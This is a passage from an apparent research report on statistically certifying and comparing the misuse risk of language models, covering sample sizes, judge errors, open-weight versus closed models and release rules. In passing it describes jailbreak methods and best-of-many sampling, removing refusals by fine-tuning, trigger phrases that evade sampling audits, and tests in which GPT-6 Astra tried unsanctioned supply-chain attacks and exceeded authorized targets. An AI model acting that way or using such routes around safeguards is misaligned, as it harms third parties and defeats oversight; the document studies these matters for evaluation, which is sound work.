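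Nova Premier may be a real example. In 52 of its 112 chemical and biological certificates, the lower bound was more than five points above the single-question rate, so the model must have failed at least seven times in 50 in each of them. But its medians were between one and three failures, which allow at most 13 such scenarios per attacker, or 52 in total, exactly the number reported. Both figures can be correct only if every scenario above the middle had at least seven failures. That split is oddly sharp, and one of the figures may be a mistake. Claude had only 11 such certificates. If the figures are correct, Claude was probably safer on these scenarios, despite having nearly the same medians.

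Averages over the scenarios would make better use of the data. Each model had 1,400 chemical and biological conversations per attacker, so a difference of about four percentage points would be statistically significant even near a failure rate of 50%. But a few very bad scenarios can dominate an average, so a careful comparison would also report the result for each scenario.

### How to test a difference

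Suppose two models fail in 30 and 22 of 50 conversations. If each model had its own random conversations, a gap this large would arise by luck more than 10% of the time. The tester can do better by giving both models the same conversations and applying McNemar's test, which uses only the conversations where exactly one of them failed. If the models are equally risky, each is equally likely to be the one that failed in any such conversation.

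If the riskier model failed in 30 conversations and the safer model failed in 22 of the same ones, only the riskier model failed in the other eight. Eight fair coin tosses all land the same way only 0.8% of the time. If the riskier model alone failed in 16 conversations and the safer model alone failed in eight, the totals would still be 30 and 22, but luck would produce a split at least this uneven 15% of the time, so the result would no longer be convincing.

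Pairing is easy for three of C3LLM's attackers, since their questions don't depend on the replies. The adaptive attacker chooses each question according to whether the model refused the last one, so two models that start with the same question soon receive different ones. It tends to send less harmful questions to a model that often refuses. The comparison still shows how well the same strategy works against each model, but not how the models would have answered the same questions.

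The tester should also fix the specification, the judge and the planned comparisons before seeing any results. Otherwise, someone can try several attackers and publish the most favorable result.

Even an honest tester has to allow for the number of comparisons. Six models form 15 pairs, and comparing each pair on eight combinations of subject and attacker gives 120 possible tests. If all the models were equally safe, about six of these tests would be significant at the usual 5% level by chance. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. For 15 pairs, this lowers the threshold to 0.33%, so the difference between Claude and gpt-oss, which has a p-value of 0.8%, is no longer significant. For the same reason, up to about 82 of the study's 1,632 intervals can be expected to miss the true rate.

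### How many conversations a ranking needs

Let *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> be the failure rates of two models. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, with separate conversations for each model, the number of conversations per model is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{7.85\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup>, where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

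| True failure rates | Conversations per model |
|---|---|
| 50% and 75% | about 55 |
| 79% and 85% | about 640 |
| 5% and 10% | about 430 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | about 23,500 |

A sample of 50 is nearly large enough to detect a difference of 25 points. The second row matches the median results of Mistral-Large and DeepSeek-R1 on random cybercrime questions. Finding out which of the two is worse in a typical scenario would therefore take about 13 times as many conversations as Wang and colleagues ran for each certificate.

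The fourth row is closer to the choice between two fairly safe models. With 50 conversations each, the model with a 2% failure rate would have more failures than the model with a 1% rate only 47% of the time. They would tie 35% of the time, and the riskier model would look safer 18% of the time. Pairing could reduce the number of conversations needed from 2,300 to about 800, but only if the safer model never failed where the riskier one passed.

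A tester could also save effort by running more conversations only for the models that are hard to separate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has released optstop, a tool that works similarly. AISI says optstop continues an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough. The Clopper–Pearson interval assumes a fixed number of conversations, so a certificate that used such a tool would need a different formula.

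### When two rates can't be compared

Sampling more conversations doesn't make two rates comparable if they measure different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates fail for this reason. For a comparison to be meaningful, they argue, the quantities behind the rates must be comparable in principle, and the tests must measure those quantities accurately. Comparing three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one would violate the first condition, however many patients were in the trial.

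One of their examples is a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for a rival attack. The study drew 392 replies to each request for its own attack and counted a success if the reply that a scoring model rated highest was harmful, but it drew only one reply to each request for the rival. If each reply had a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 would be harmful 98% of the time. The gap between 89% and 31% therefore can't show which attack is better.

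Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that changing the number of attempts can reverse a ranking. On Vicuna, a small open-weight model, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat one based on nested fictional stories by 32 percentage points. When the researchers allowed the story attack five replies instead of one and cut the rewriting attack from five searches to one, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. The number of attempts matters even without a jailbreak. Llama 2 gave no harmful reply when they sent each of 50 requests once, but when they sent each one 100 times, a language model acting as judge found at least one harmful reply to half of the requests.

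C3LLM meets the first condition within its own study. It tests every model against the same four attackers, gives each model five chances to fail and applies the same rule for failure. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining these things in a "probabilistic threat model", which consists of a distribution of harmful goals, the conditions of the attack and a criterion for success. A certificate's specification defines the same things. But certificates from two teams with different specifications are no more comparable than two ordinary attack success rates. The same is true of a five-question certificate and a single-question test.

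Whether C3LLM meets the second condition depends largely on the judge. Using the same judge for every model isn't enough, because it may make different errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true failure rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge flags 76% of the first model's harmful replies and 16% of its harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second model. With about 200 conversations per model, a tester would have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference where none exists, and a larger sample would make this error more likely.

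Such errors do occur. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook safe responses from Claude 2.1 for harmful ones but rarely made that mistake with other models. They recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model, which Wang and colleagues don't do. Errors of this kind couldn't plausibly account for the whole gap between DeepSeek-R1 and Claude on random cybercrime questions. But a false gap of 14 points is larger than many of the gaps between neighboring models in C3LLM's results. For example, gpt-oss and Llama are only about four points apart on cybercrime conversations that stay on topic.

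Rankings of models seem to depend less on how replies are judged than rankings of attacks do. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight attacks on three small models and judged the replies with three automated methods. Translating requests into rarely used languages was the most successful attack, at 96.0%, under a method that only checks for standard refusal phrases. It was the least successful, at 2.7%, under a language model that rates how specific and convincing the answers are. But if one averages their results over the eight attacks, Llama 2 is safest, Qwen3 second and Vicuna last under all three methods.

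| Judge | Llama 2 | Qwen3 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check for refusal phrases | 45% | 74% | 87% |
| Trained classifier | 15% | 18% | 28% |
| Language model | 10% | 23% | 47% |

The order is less stable for any single attack. The check for refusal phrases counts the rewriting attack as successful on 50 of 50 requests for Qwen3 and 49 of 50 for Vicuna. With the language model as judge, the counts are 2 and 32. A ranking that averaged over several attackers, such as C3LLM's four, would probably be more reliable than one based on a single attacker.

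### Opposite rankings of two agents

In 2026, OpenAI and AISI ranked GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in opposite orders. Both tested the models as agents, which carry out tasks by themselves using software tools. The tests measured how often the agents exceeded their instructions, so the rates aren't certificates of harmful advice, but the same questions about ranking apply.

AISI gave the agents simulated hacking challenges with a list of permitted targets. In these scenarios, earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on. One language model had written the 100 scenarios, and another simulated the network and the people in it. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra tried to slip malicious code into outside software in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for Sol.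 GPT-5.5, an even older model that AISI tested on fewer scenarios, never did.

The difference between Astra and Sol is too large to be due to chance. AISI ran each scenario five times, and runs of the same scenario may give similar results. But even if all five runs always agreed, leaving only about 100 independent results per model, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 10,000 times.

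The choice of scenarios doesn't explain it either. AISI had selected ten scenarios because Astra misbehaved most often in them in early tests, which could exaggerate its rate. Astra took forbidden actions in 26 of 50 runs on those ten. If those scenarios made up a tenth of all the runs, Astra's rate of completed attacks would still be at least 26% without them.

The instructions had a larger effect than the choice of model. When AISI added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, Astra's rate of forbidden actions on the ten scenarios fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. A less capable agent could also get a lower rate without being more obedient, because some runs ended while the agent was still trying to pass a website's CAPTCHA. Souly and colleagues say the main limitation is that the agents may have recognized the simulation. The researchers had also switched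 off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such attacks.

OpenAI's own test ranked the two models in the opposite order. On its launch page for Astra, OpenAI reports that on difficult or impossible tasks, Sol went beyond its authorized targets 48% of the time and Astra 0%. This test, too, ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in production. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a larger simulation with 54,218 tasks, in which Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehavior and Sol received 73. If both models ran the same number of tasks, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 1,000 times.

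Both rankings can be correct, because the tests covered different situations, though OpenAI had an interest in showing that its new model was better behaved. Socket, a software security company, concludes that Astra behaved better in the settings OpenAI tested, which doesn't establish that it will respect limits everywhere. A buyer would need to know which test was more like their intended work, and a single overall ranking wouldn't show this.

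A handful of runs is sometimes enough to rank two models. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that on AISI's most difficult simulated company network, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, while Sol never succeeded. Even if Sol made only five attempts, the chance of such a complete split between it and GPT-6 Astra would be about 1 in 4,400 if the two models were equally capable. The two Astra models have the same success rate but differ in cost. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

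A setup error gave the models more access to the simulated network than AISI had intended. This makes the success rates a poor guide to how the models would do against a real company, but it damages the ranking less, as long as it helped all the models.

### "Similarly safe or safer"

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a category of "similarly safe or safer" models, so a comparison between two models can have regulatory consequences. A developer using certificates to show that its model belongs in this category would need to do more than test for a difference and find none. A test with a small sample usually misses a difference even when there is one, so a developer could meet that standard by testing as little as possible.

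The developer would instead have to choose a margin in advance and show that the new model is worse by no more than that. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. Under two of the attackers, Claude's median on chemical and biological scenarios was one failure in 50 and Nova Premier's was two. A 95% interval for the difference runs from Nova Premier failing seven percentage points less often to failing 12 points more often, so these results would not pass the test with any reasonable margin.

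If both models have a true failure rate *p* and the margin is δ, an 80% chance of passing at the one-sided 5% level requires roughly

$$n\approx\frac{6.2\times 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

conversations per model. With a failure rate of 2% and a margin of one percentage point, this comes to about 2,400. Halving the margin quadruples the number.

The choice of reference model matters as much as the sample size. A model that is no worse than DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime could still fail most of the time. If each new model only has to be within one point of its predecessor, risk could rise by ten points over ten generations even though every model passed its comparison. To prevent this, the developer would have to compare each new model with the same original reference, using the same specification and judge, and keep that reference model available for testing.

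## Open-weight and closed models under the same black-box test

Of the six models that Wang and colleagues certified, Claude Sonnet 4 and Nova Premier are closed, and the other four have open weights. The two closed models had the two lowest median failure rates in all eight combinations of subject and attacker. If openness made no difference, the closed models would still have the two lowest rates by chance one time in 15, so six models are too few to show whether openness matters. Whether the results mean that open-weight models are more dangerous also depends on what the researchers tested in each case.

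### The case for a single table

Wang and colleagues say that their method applies "equally" to open and closed models because it needs only black-box access. The tester sends every model questions from the same pool and uses the same judge and formula. Providers don't have to hand over anything, so they can't choose which evidence outsiders see. A method that needed weights would exclude closed models from the comparison, including most of the strongest ones.

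Companies could use such a comparison to choose between running an open-weight model themselves and renting access to a closed one. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a report on Chinese AI models, finds that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely because of their cost, customization and near-frontier performance, and that much of this use is hard to track. Developers' own safety reports are a poor basis for comparing open and closed models if each developer uses its own prompts and judge.

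The statistical part of the claim is correct because the Clopper–Pearson formula works for any system that receives messages and returns replies, but two equally valid intervals can still describe different kinds of system.

### Model or service

When a tester sends a question to a closed service, the reply may come from the model or from a filter that stepped in, as Nova Premier's guardrails often did in C3LLM's tests. Someone who downloads Llama-3.3-70B gets none of the filters that a hosting company might put around it. A tester could certify at least three different things:

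| What the tester runs | Question the certificate answers |
|---|---|
| The bare model | How often does it fail for someone who runs it on their own machine, or who has got past the filters? |
| The model with the safeguards its developer recommends | How often would it fail for customers of a company that follows the developer's advice? |
| The deployed service, with the provider's filters and hidden instructions | How often does it fail for the people who use that service? |

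Meta publishes Llama Guard, a separate model that labels messages and replies as safe or unsafe, and a company can run it alongside Llama. That company would learn more from a certificate for the pair than from one for Llama alone, but it would learn little about the risk from an attacker who downloads Llama and runs it without Llama Guard.

A bare Llama can still reasonably be compared with the Nova Premier service, because the comparison reflects what each developer has made available to attackers. But it doesn't show which developer trained its model better. Wang and colleagues conclude from the effect of jailbreak text on Mistral-Large and DeepSeek-R1 that these models need more safety training, but a good filter might have lowered their certified failure rates as much as more training would.

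A simple formula shows how much a filter can hide. If the bare model fails in a share *p*<sub>bare</sub> of conversations and the filter stops a share *b* of those failures, the service fails at the rate

$$p_{\text{service}}=p_{\text{bare}}\,(1-b)$$

If a model fails half the time and a filter stops 95% of those failures, the measured failure rate is 2.5%. An unfiltered model that fails 10% of the time looks four times worse. But if someone bypasses the filter, the first model fails five times as often as the second.

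A black-box tester can partly separate the model's behavior from the filter's if the service shows when it has blocked something. Suppose a service fails in two of 50 conversations and visibly blocks a reply in 20 others. Without the filter, the model would have failed in 2 to 22 of the 50 conversations (4% to 44%), before allowing for chance. Only the provider, or a tester with its help, could narrow this range by switching the filter off.

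Whoever runs an open-weight model also picks the temperature and writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. On a consumer chatbot, the provider normally controls both. In one experiment by Nazeri and colleagues, a guaranteed lower bound on a small Llama model's risk rose from about 4 × 10<sup>−19</sup> at a temperature of 0.2 to 4 × 10<sup>−7</sup> at 1.0. The true risk may not have risen by the same factor, because each bound includes only the harmful replies that a short search found. Still, a certificate at one temperature is weak evidence about the risk at other temperatures, which the user of an open-weight model is free to choose.

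### What people do with the weights

A person with the weights can also change the model. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, a paper on a verification method of that name, point out that an adversary can remove guardrails and filters from an open-weight model. Retraining can weaken the refusals that the developer trained into the weights. Qi and colleagues (2023), whom *BEAVER* cites, found that fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) can compromise a model's safety even when users don't intend it to.

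Let *A* be the set of alterations that people could afford to make, including no alteration at all, and let *p*(*a*) be the failure rate of the copy that alteration *a* produces. Then

$$\max_{a\in A}p(a)\;\ge\;p(\text{no alteration})$$

because an attacker can always use the original. A lower bound on the released model's failure rate is therefore also a lower bound for the worst copy. An upper bound on the released model says nothing about that copy. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 conversations without a failure and certifies a rate below 1 in 1,000. If one person then strips out the refusals and shares the result, other attackers can download a version that fails most of the time.

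The developer could alter the model before release, as an attacker would, and certify the altered copies. A high failure rate would be a valid warning, but a low one would show only that this attempt didn't work. Attackers can take as long as they like to find a better one, and they can use techniques invented after the release.

*Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's report on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, notes that nobody can patch the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The provider of a closed service can block a newly discovered jailbreak for all users at once. A certificate of danger may therefore go out of date within days for a closed model, but it remains true of every unaltered copy of an open-weight model.

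Closed models face these risks too. Jailbreaks can defeat their filters, thieves might steal their weights, and a provider that lets customers fine-tune a model can end up hosting less safe versions of it. Outsiders can also copy some of a closed model's abilities by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee finds that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models rests on capabilities extracted from American ones. If that is right, a closed model's abilities can reappear in an open-weight model without the filters responsible for the original's good certificate. However, the committee is making a case for American alternatives, and outsiders cannot easily establish how much of a model's ability came from distillation.

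Open weights have an advantage for certification too, because they stay the same. Years later, a tester can download the file, check that it is identical to the original, and repeat the test. A provider can change a closed service at any time without telling anyone, so a certificate describes the service only as it was during the test. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that developers publish certified failure rates with their weights. Anyone adopting the model could then recompute the rates, or test it with prompts closer to their own use.

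### Comparing models with the safeguards off

If attackers can easily remove an open-weight model's refusals, its certified refusal rate matters less than what it can do without them. In the product for expected harm, *p* is then close to 1, and differences between models come mainly from *u*, the chance that a reply gives the attacker a usable new ability. Testers have to measure capability to compare models on *u*.

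In April 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, on a suite of benchmarks and concluded that its capabilities were about eight months behind the frontier. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* lists the areas tested: cybersecurity, software development, mathematics, natural sciences and abstract reasoning. DeepSeek presents the model as roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but CAISI placed it closer to the older GPT-5, except in mathematics, where it nearly matched the best American models. CAISI also found that the gap between the US and China was widening, whereas an independent index from Artificial Analysis shows it holding fairly steady, which is a reason not to rely on either trend alone. The Decoder suspects CAISI of a political agenda.

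A later assessment bears more directly on misuse. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with other models on ExploitBench. It measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the tasks involve 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine. A second test simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The comparison also includes GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that CAISI has assessed separately.

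| Result | Leading US closed models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on ExploitBench | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws turned into full control of the target | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Average progress through the 32-step network attack | 28.5 steps | 17 steps | 11 steps |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed model did so in six or seven. With ten attempts each, one success against six is just short of significance at the 5% level, and one against seven is just past it. The closed model also made more progress on average and did better on ExploitBench, so it is safe to say that Kimi K3 was less capable.

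The institutes disabled the closed models' system-level safeguards for these tests to measure maximum capability, but the public versions have those safeguards switched on. Kimi K3's own safeguards blocked neither exploit development nor the simulated attack. The table therefore compares the models with few effective restrictions, which is a fair comparison of capability but a poor guide to where an attacker would get the most help today. Kimi K3 could easily be more useful to an attacker than a more capable closed model. If the ExploitBench score is used as a crude measure of the help a model can give, this would be true when the closed service's safeguards stopped more than about 58% of its model's help.

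A tester can certify a deployed service without the provider's cooperation. Testing a closed model without its safeguards requires the provider's help, because members of the public can't switch those safeguards off.

AISI had earlier estimated that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from a gap of six to ten months at the start of 2025. If a gap of this size persists, the filters on a closed service keep a dangerous ability from attackers only until an open-weight model with weak safeguards catches up. A good certificate for the service is evidence about that period but doesn't help much afterwards.

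### What token probabilities add

A user of a closed service usually sees only the finished reply, but anyone running an open-weight model can also read the probability it assigns to each possible next token. BEAVER uses these probabilities to bound the risk of a single prompt with certainty.

Like Nazeri and colleagues' method, it searches the tree of possible replies. At each step it takes the most probable unfinished reply and runs the model once to get the probabilities of all possible next tokens. When a reply is complete, a fixed rule labels it as acceptable or as a violation. Let *v* be the total probability of the violations found so far and *w* the total probability of everything still unresolved. The true failure rate *p* for that prompt must satisfy

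$$v\;\le\;p\;\le\;v+w$$

since the unresolved replies might all be acceptable or might all be violations. The interval can only shrink as the search continues, and it is valid whenever the tester stops. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that always expanding the most probable unfinished reply is the quickest way to resolve everything above a given probability.

In a toy example, a model has to list the files in a folder, and the rule forbids commands that delete files or change permissions. After eight runs, acceptable replies account for 58% of the total probability and one reply that breaks the rule accounts for 9%. The other 33% is unresolved, so the failure rate is between 9% and 42%. This range needs no confidence level, because the method adds up the probabilities instead of estimating them from a sample.

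To cover a whole distribution of prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 prompts at random for each of three tasks and applied BEAVER to each one. The tasks tested whether a model would reveal email addresses from the Enron corpus (a public collection of a bankrupt company's emails), write insecure code, or continue a text in a toxic way. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with an adversarial system prompt. They called a prompt risky if BEAVER could prove a failure rate above 10%, and computed a Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of such prompts:

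| Model | Privacy | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2–56.8% | 29.0–40.0% | 13.8–22.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.6–54.1% | 33.4–44.8% | 90.3–96.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.2–59.7% | 34.4–45.8% | 83.0–90.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 46.5–58.1% | 27.1–37.9% | 25.8–36.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44.5–56.1% | 45.9–57.4% | 89.5–95.6% |

For each model, at least 42% of the privacy prompts are risky, with 95% confidence. The five intervals overlap, and Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that they can't say which model leaks least. A risky prompt may leak an address only slightly more than 10% of the time, so the result guarantees only that the average chance of a leak is at least about 4%. Some leaks may also be guesses, because each prompt gives five people's addresses at the same email provider or company, and a model could work out a sixth from the pattern without having memorized it.

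The upper ends of the intervals are easy to misread because BEAVER often runs out of budget or reaches its cutoff before it can classify a prompt. Wadhwa and colleagues count these open prompts as not risky. On insecure code, Qwen3-4B had 103 risky prompts, 54 safe ones and 143 open ones. Counting all the open prompts as risky would raise the upper bound on the share of risky prompts from 40% to 86%.

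This also affects comparisons. The toxicity results don't establish which of the two Qwen3 models is safer, even though their intervals don't overlap and the smaller model looks safer. The smaller model had between 54 and 158 risky prompts in the sample, depending on the 104 unresolved ones, and the larger model had between 93 and 226. Both had fewer than Llama-3.3-70B, which had at least 279.

Wadhwa and colleagues report that BEAVER found up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method did within the same computing budget. That method was also meant to give certainty. It added up the probabilities of distinct replies drawn at random, so it gained nothing from drawing the same reply twice. An ordinary black-box tester would count failures instead, and would find many of these prompts quickly. If a model gives a toxic reply to a prompt three quarters of the time, ten replies will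 include at least four toxic ones more than 99% of the time, and four are enough for a lower bound above 10%. At 32 tokens per reply, this takes at most 320 runs of the model. BEAVER used 511 per prompt on average for Llama on this task, though it often kept going after it had settled whether the prompt was risky. The black-box tester has to accept a small chance of error, but access to the model's probabilities seems to save little work when failures are common.

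In principle, BEAVER's larger advantage is that it can prove a prompt safe, which Nazeri and colleagues' method can't do. In the experiments, "safe" meant a failure rate of at most 10%, which would be far too high for weapons advice. Replies were limited to 16 tokens for email addresses and 32 for the other tasks. Suppose a model gives its most likely next token a probability of 90% at every step. After 66 tokens, the probability of its most likely reply falls below 0.1%, the cutoff for code and toxicity. Instructions for a weapon would take hundreds of tokens, so the search would stop before completing a single reply, and the bounds would still run from 0% to 100%. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that longer replies require more computation, and they tested nothing resembling catastrophic misuse.

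### Adding up rare harmful replies

Unlike BEAVER, the search by Nazeri and colleagues uses the model's internal activations to decide where to look. They average the activations for 64 harmful replies to a prompt and for 64 harmless ones, and take the difference between the two averages as a "harmful" direction. The search then favors unfinished replies that are probable and close to that direction.

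The search was tried on three open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was asked for the ingredients of an explosive. Ordinary sampling found no harmful reply, so the 95% interval for the risk ran from zero to about 5%. With the same number of tokens, the search gave a guaranteed lower bound of 6 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, or 1 in 1.7 million. It also found an improbable opening token that tended to lead to harmful replies. A developer could use that token in further training.

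The guarantee is less useful when the bound is extremely small. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the highest lower bound was about 3 × 10<sup>−14</sup>. If this were the true risk, a service that received the same prompt a million times a day would produce one harmful reply every 90,000 years. The true risk could be far higher, but we can't tell from the bound how much higher. In this experiment and two others, the judge was a list of three terms, so even a refusal that mentioned one of them would count as harmful.

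Wadhwa and colleagues reimplemented this method and gave it the same budget per prompt as BEAVER. It identified fewer risky prompts than BEAVER did. The comparison comes from BEAVER's developers, but the result is plausible for their tasks, because failures were common there and Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for rare ones.

### Is black-box access enough?

One argument for giving auditors more than black-box access is that sampling is unlikely to find some failures. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that the behavior of Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. In an extreme case, someone could train a model to behave well until it receives a particular phrase. A certificate based on a million conversations without that phrase would be valid but wouldn't reveal the problem. An auditor with the weights could at least look for unusual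 internal states. The auditor could also test how easily retraining removes the model's refusals, and check whether a low failure rate comes from the model or from a filter around it.

Chaudhary and colleagues reply in *Lumos* that traditional white-box verification methods don't work for modern language models. These methods calculate what range of outputs a network could produce from a range of inputs. Each step has to allow some slack, which builds up in a very large network until the final range is too wide to be informative. A method built for one architecture may also not work for another.

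The reply is convincing against methods that try to prove something about every possible input. It is much weaker against BEAVER, which runs the model in the usual way and reads the token probabilities without analyzing the weights. Wadhwa and colleagues used BEAVER on a model with 70 billion parameters. At about two minutes per prompt, with 32 prompts running at once, it processed all 300 prompts of a task in under 25 minutes on one or two graphics processors. Gagandeep Singh is an author of both the BEAVER paper and *Lumos*. *Lumos* defends black-box certification, but it relies on BEAVER for one of its main results, the finding about Qwen-3 4B and private email information, and so needed more than black-box access for that result.

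Extra access doesn't always lead to better evidence. Some models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and an auditor might read the chain to judge whether the answer will be safe. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 chains for each of ten coding prompts from two open-weight reasoning models. For the chains whose draft code passed the security check, they used BEAVER to bound the risk of the answer that would follow. The answer was still risky after 22% of those chains for one model and 49% for the other, so an auditor who read only the reasoning would have missed these failures.

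Unequal access also distorts comparisons. With token probabilities, a tester can prove that an open-weight model has a small chance of failing, but a black-box test would probably miss the same chance in a closed model. If one table mixed the two kinds of evidence, the open-weight model would look worse because its developer had allowed closer inspection. For a ranking, it would be fairer to give every model the same black-box test and report anything learned from the weights separately. The developer of a closed model could run BEAVER on its own model before release, as Wadhwa and colleagues suggest, but outsiders would have to trust the developer's report of the result.

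## What a developer can decide from a certificate before release

A developer that tests its own model has advantages over an outside tester. It can switch the filters off, repeat the test after every change, and withhold the model if the result is bad. It might use sampled conversations to find failures to fix, to check a new version against the old one, to choose safeguards, or to decide whether to release the model. The release decision requires a far stronger certificate than the other three uses do.

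### Fixing, comparing and filtering

To fix failures, a developer needs transcripts more than an interval. Random sampling is good at finding common failures. A kind of failure that occurs in 5% of conversations has a 92% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 50, but one that occurs in 1% has only about a 40% chance. Human red-teamers are better at finding the rare ones because they can follow up on whatever almost worked. In its technical report on Nova Premier, Amazon (2025) describes red-teaming by its own staff, automated tools and outside firms, and says it used the findings to improve the model before launch. After retraining a model on the conversations it failed, a developer needs new conversations to test whether the model learned anything beyond those cases.

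A developer can compare a new model with its previous version without deciding how much risk is acceptable in absolute terms. The developer decides beforehand how much worse the new version may be, then gives both versions the same conversations. However, the permitted increases in risk can add up over many generations, a problem that also affects "similarly safe or safer" models.

When a developer compares many filters and picks the best one, that filter's score usually overstates how well it works. Suppose a developer tries 20 filter settings on 50 new conversations each, and every setting lets the model fail 5% of the time. There is an 80% chance that at least one setting will have no failures in its 50 conversations. The developer can still use these results to pick a setting, but the certificate for that setting has to come from a fresh sample. The developer also has to check how many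 harmless requests each setting blocks, or it will end up choosing one that blocks everything.

### A worked release rule

In *Lumos*, Chaudhary and colleagues give an example of a specification that requires a model to respond safely to harm-eliciting prompts with a probability of at least 0.99. A developer could turn this into a rule and release the model only if the one-sided 95% upper bound on its failure rate is below 1%. The 50 samples that the Illinois group normally draws are too few to satisfy this rule, even if none of them is a failure.

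The developer has to fix the limit before seeing any results. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) shows why, using a similar rule for systems that send a task through several language models in stages. The operator sets a risk budget, and the system is either certified at that budget or not. On a set of school mathematics problems, the system failed at budgets of 0.20 and 0.25 and passed at every tested budget from 0.30 upwards, so an operator who could choose the budget afterwards would choose 0.30.

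The developer also has to settle the sample size and the specification, including the judge, the filters and the system prompt. The rule allows no failures in 300 conversations, up to four in 1,000 and up to 20 in 3,000.

The developer also has to decide in advance what happens if the model doesn't pass. In the cascade method, the operator switches to a fallback policy chosen beforehand. A developer might delay the release, restrict it to vetted customers, or add a filter and test again. If it repeats the 300-conversation test until the model passes, the 5% error rate no longer applies. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of passing once, but a 22% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The developer can correct for this by halving the permitted error with each attempt, starting at 2.5%, so that the total never exceeds 5%. The first test then needs 368 conversations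 without a failure, the second 437 and the third 505.

### The two errors

A release rule can let a dangerous model through or hold a safe one back. This table gives the chance that a model passes:

| True failure rate | 300 conversations, no failures allowed | 1,000 conversations, up to 4 allowed | 3,000 conversations, up to 20 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 99.6% | almost 100% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 44% | 92% |
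| 1% | 4.9% | 2.9% | 3.5% |
| 2% | 0.2% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

If the rule leads the developer to release a model it should have withheld, much of the harm falls on people who may never have used the model and had no say in the decision. If the rule leads the developer to withhold a model it should have released, the developer loses revenue and its customers have to wait. Some of those customers may be defenders, such as security teams that would have used the model to find flaws in their own software.

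With 300 conversations, the rule blocks the release of a model 78% of the time even if its failure rate is half the permitted limit. The developer can reduce this to 8% by running 3,000 conversations, while the chance of releasing a model at the limit stays below 5%. The developer pays for the extra conversations, which seems fair because it profits from the release.

The opposite rule, to release a model unless the lower bound is above 1%, would reward a developer for testing less. With the usual two-sided interval and 50 conversations, a model that fails in 3% of conversations, three times the limit, would have an 81% chance of passing.

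Even under the stricter rule, the share of released models that exceed the limit can be higher than 5%, because it depends on which models developers submit as well as on the test. Suppose developers submit 100 models, of which 90 fail just over 1% of the time and ten fail 0.1% of the time. If each is tested on 300 conversations, about four of the 90 and seven of the ten would pass, so more than a third of the released models would be over the limit.

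### Where the limit would come from

A limit of 1% is a round number and would need to be justified. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) examine how other industries set risk thresholds, which are limits on how likely a harm of a given severity may be. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

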